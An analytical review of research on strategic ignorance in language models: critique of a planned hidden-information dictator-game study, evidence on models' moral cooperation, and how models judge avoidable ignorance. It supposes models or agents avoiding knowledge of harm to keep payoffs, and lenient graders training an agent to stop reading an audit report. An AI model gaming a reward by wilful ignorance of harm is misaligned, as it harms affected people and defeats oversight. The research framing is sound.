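Hua's planned sample is small for the effect it is meant to detect. Hua will run each combination of instructions and game version 40 times, add another 40 runs if the results are large or unclear, and treat a difference of ten percentage points as meaningful. If the model reveals the payoffs about half the time, the 95% margin of error on a difference is about 22 points with 40 runs per version and about 15 with 80. In Exley and Kessler's study, people's ignorance rates in the dictator game and the self/self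 control differed by ten points. A model that behaved like those people would reach Hua's threshold only about half the time. The result will be much clearer if the model nearly always reveals the payoffs. If it does so in all 40 runs, its true ignorance rate is probably below 9%.

Even a clear result might be weak evidence about self-image. Language models learn from human writing, so a model could reproduce human excuses without having a self-image to protect. A model that always looked might do so because its training rewarded thoroughness, or because it recognised a famous experiment. An absence of wiggle room would also not favour self-signalling over the other theories. Rabin's rule-follower, for example, avoids information so that an action stays permitted, which doesn't require a self-image. The study will be better evidence of how models behave than of why people avoid information.

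Results also depend on which model plays. The plan refers to a single language model, but inspection rates in SAFE ranged from 48% to 96% across four models, so a finding about one would have been a poor guide to the others.

Hua will also ask 100 to 150 people to judge choices made with and without the information. The plan's description of the study predicts that people will blame uninformed choices less than identical informed ones, but its formal hypothesis predicts that people will blame the uninformed choices more. The studies that Kirfel and colleagues review support the first prediction.

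In March 2026, Hua added human decision-makers, who will play under the original payoffs, with a more expensive fair option, or with greater harm to the recipient. The amended entry in the American Economic Association's trial registry has a more open title, about when moral wiggle room arises (AEA RCT Registry, 2026). The extra versions could retest van der Weele's finding that ignorance depends more on the cost of fairness than on its benefit to others. When Hua last updated the entry, on April 30, 2026, the study was still in development, with an end date of December 31. No results seem to have appeared since, and no other published study appears to have tested a language model in the hidden-information game.

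### Do models have anything to gain from ignorance?

Strategic ignorance is useful to a model only if knowing how its choices affect others would lead it to give something up. Older models did give up payoffs when they knew the moral stakes. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine models play repeated games in which cooperating cost them money. In one game, the model played the head of a technology company that could gain customers by training on data that violated users' privacy.

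All nine models cooperated more when the game had a moral setting like this than when it was described neutrally. GPT-4o-mini's cooperation rose from 33% to 76%, and its payoff fell from 68% to 24% of the possible range. At the other extreme, Qwen-3-235B-A22B's cooperation rose from 0% to 8%. Knowing the moral facts therefore reduced GPT-4o-mini's payoff much more than Qwen's. If both models were trained to maximise their payoffs but kept these reactions, GPT-4o-mini would have far more to gain by avoiding the facts. But Backmann and colleagues told the models the facts from the start, so the experiment can't show whether any of them would have avoided the facts if they could.

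### How models judge other people's ignorance

Models are fairly strict about people not knowing what they could easily have found out. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, about two patients who need the same kidney. One patient has smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs. That patient either knew this could damage the kidneys, didn't know but could easily have found out, or didn't know and had no easy way to find out.

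The models rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement that it would be the patient's own fault if they missed out on the kidney. The average was 3.8 if the patient had known and 1.5 if the patient could not easily have known. The overall average implies a score of about 3.4 for the patient who did not know but could have found out. Compared with how they judged the patient who knew, the models were therefore only about a sixth as lenient toward avoidable ignorance as toward unavoidable ignorance. People in the original study were harsher overall and hardly distinguished between the three cases. Their average scores differed by at most 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

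Unlike the ignorant dictators, these patients mainly harmed themselves. They may also never have thought of checking, so they were closer to careless than to strategically ignorant. The models might judge someone even more harshly for deliberately refusing to look, but the study didn't test this.

A model that blames other people for avoidable ignorance may not seek out the information itself. Even within this study, the models' judgements had little influence on their decisions. They mostly agreed that the patient with the unhealthy behaviour was responsible for it, yet they allocated the kidney at random in 83% of cases, while 68% of people gave it to the other patient. Hosseini and colleagues examined explanations from five of the models and found that the models usually acknowledged the patient's responsibility but rejected it as an unfair basis for the choice.

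The models' strictness could be more useful if developers had them grade other agents. Lenient graders could teach the purchasing agent to stop reading the audit report. But a grader that treated avoidable ignorance of harm almost like knowledge of it would probably keep the agent reading, as long as the record showed that the report was available and the grader learned of the harm.
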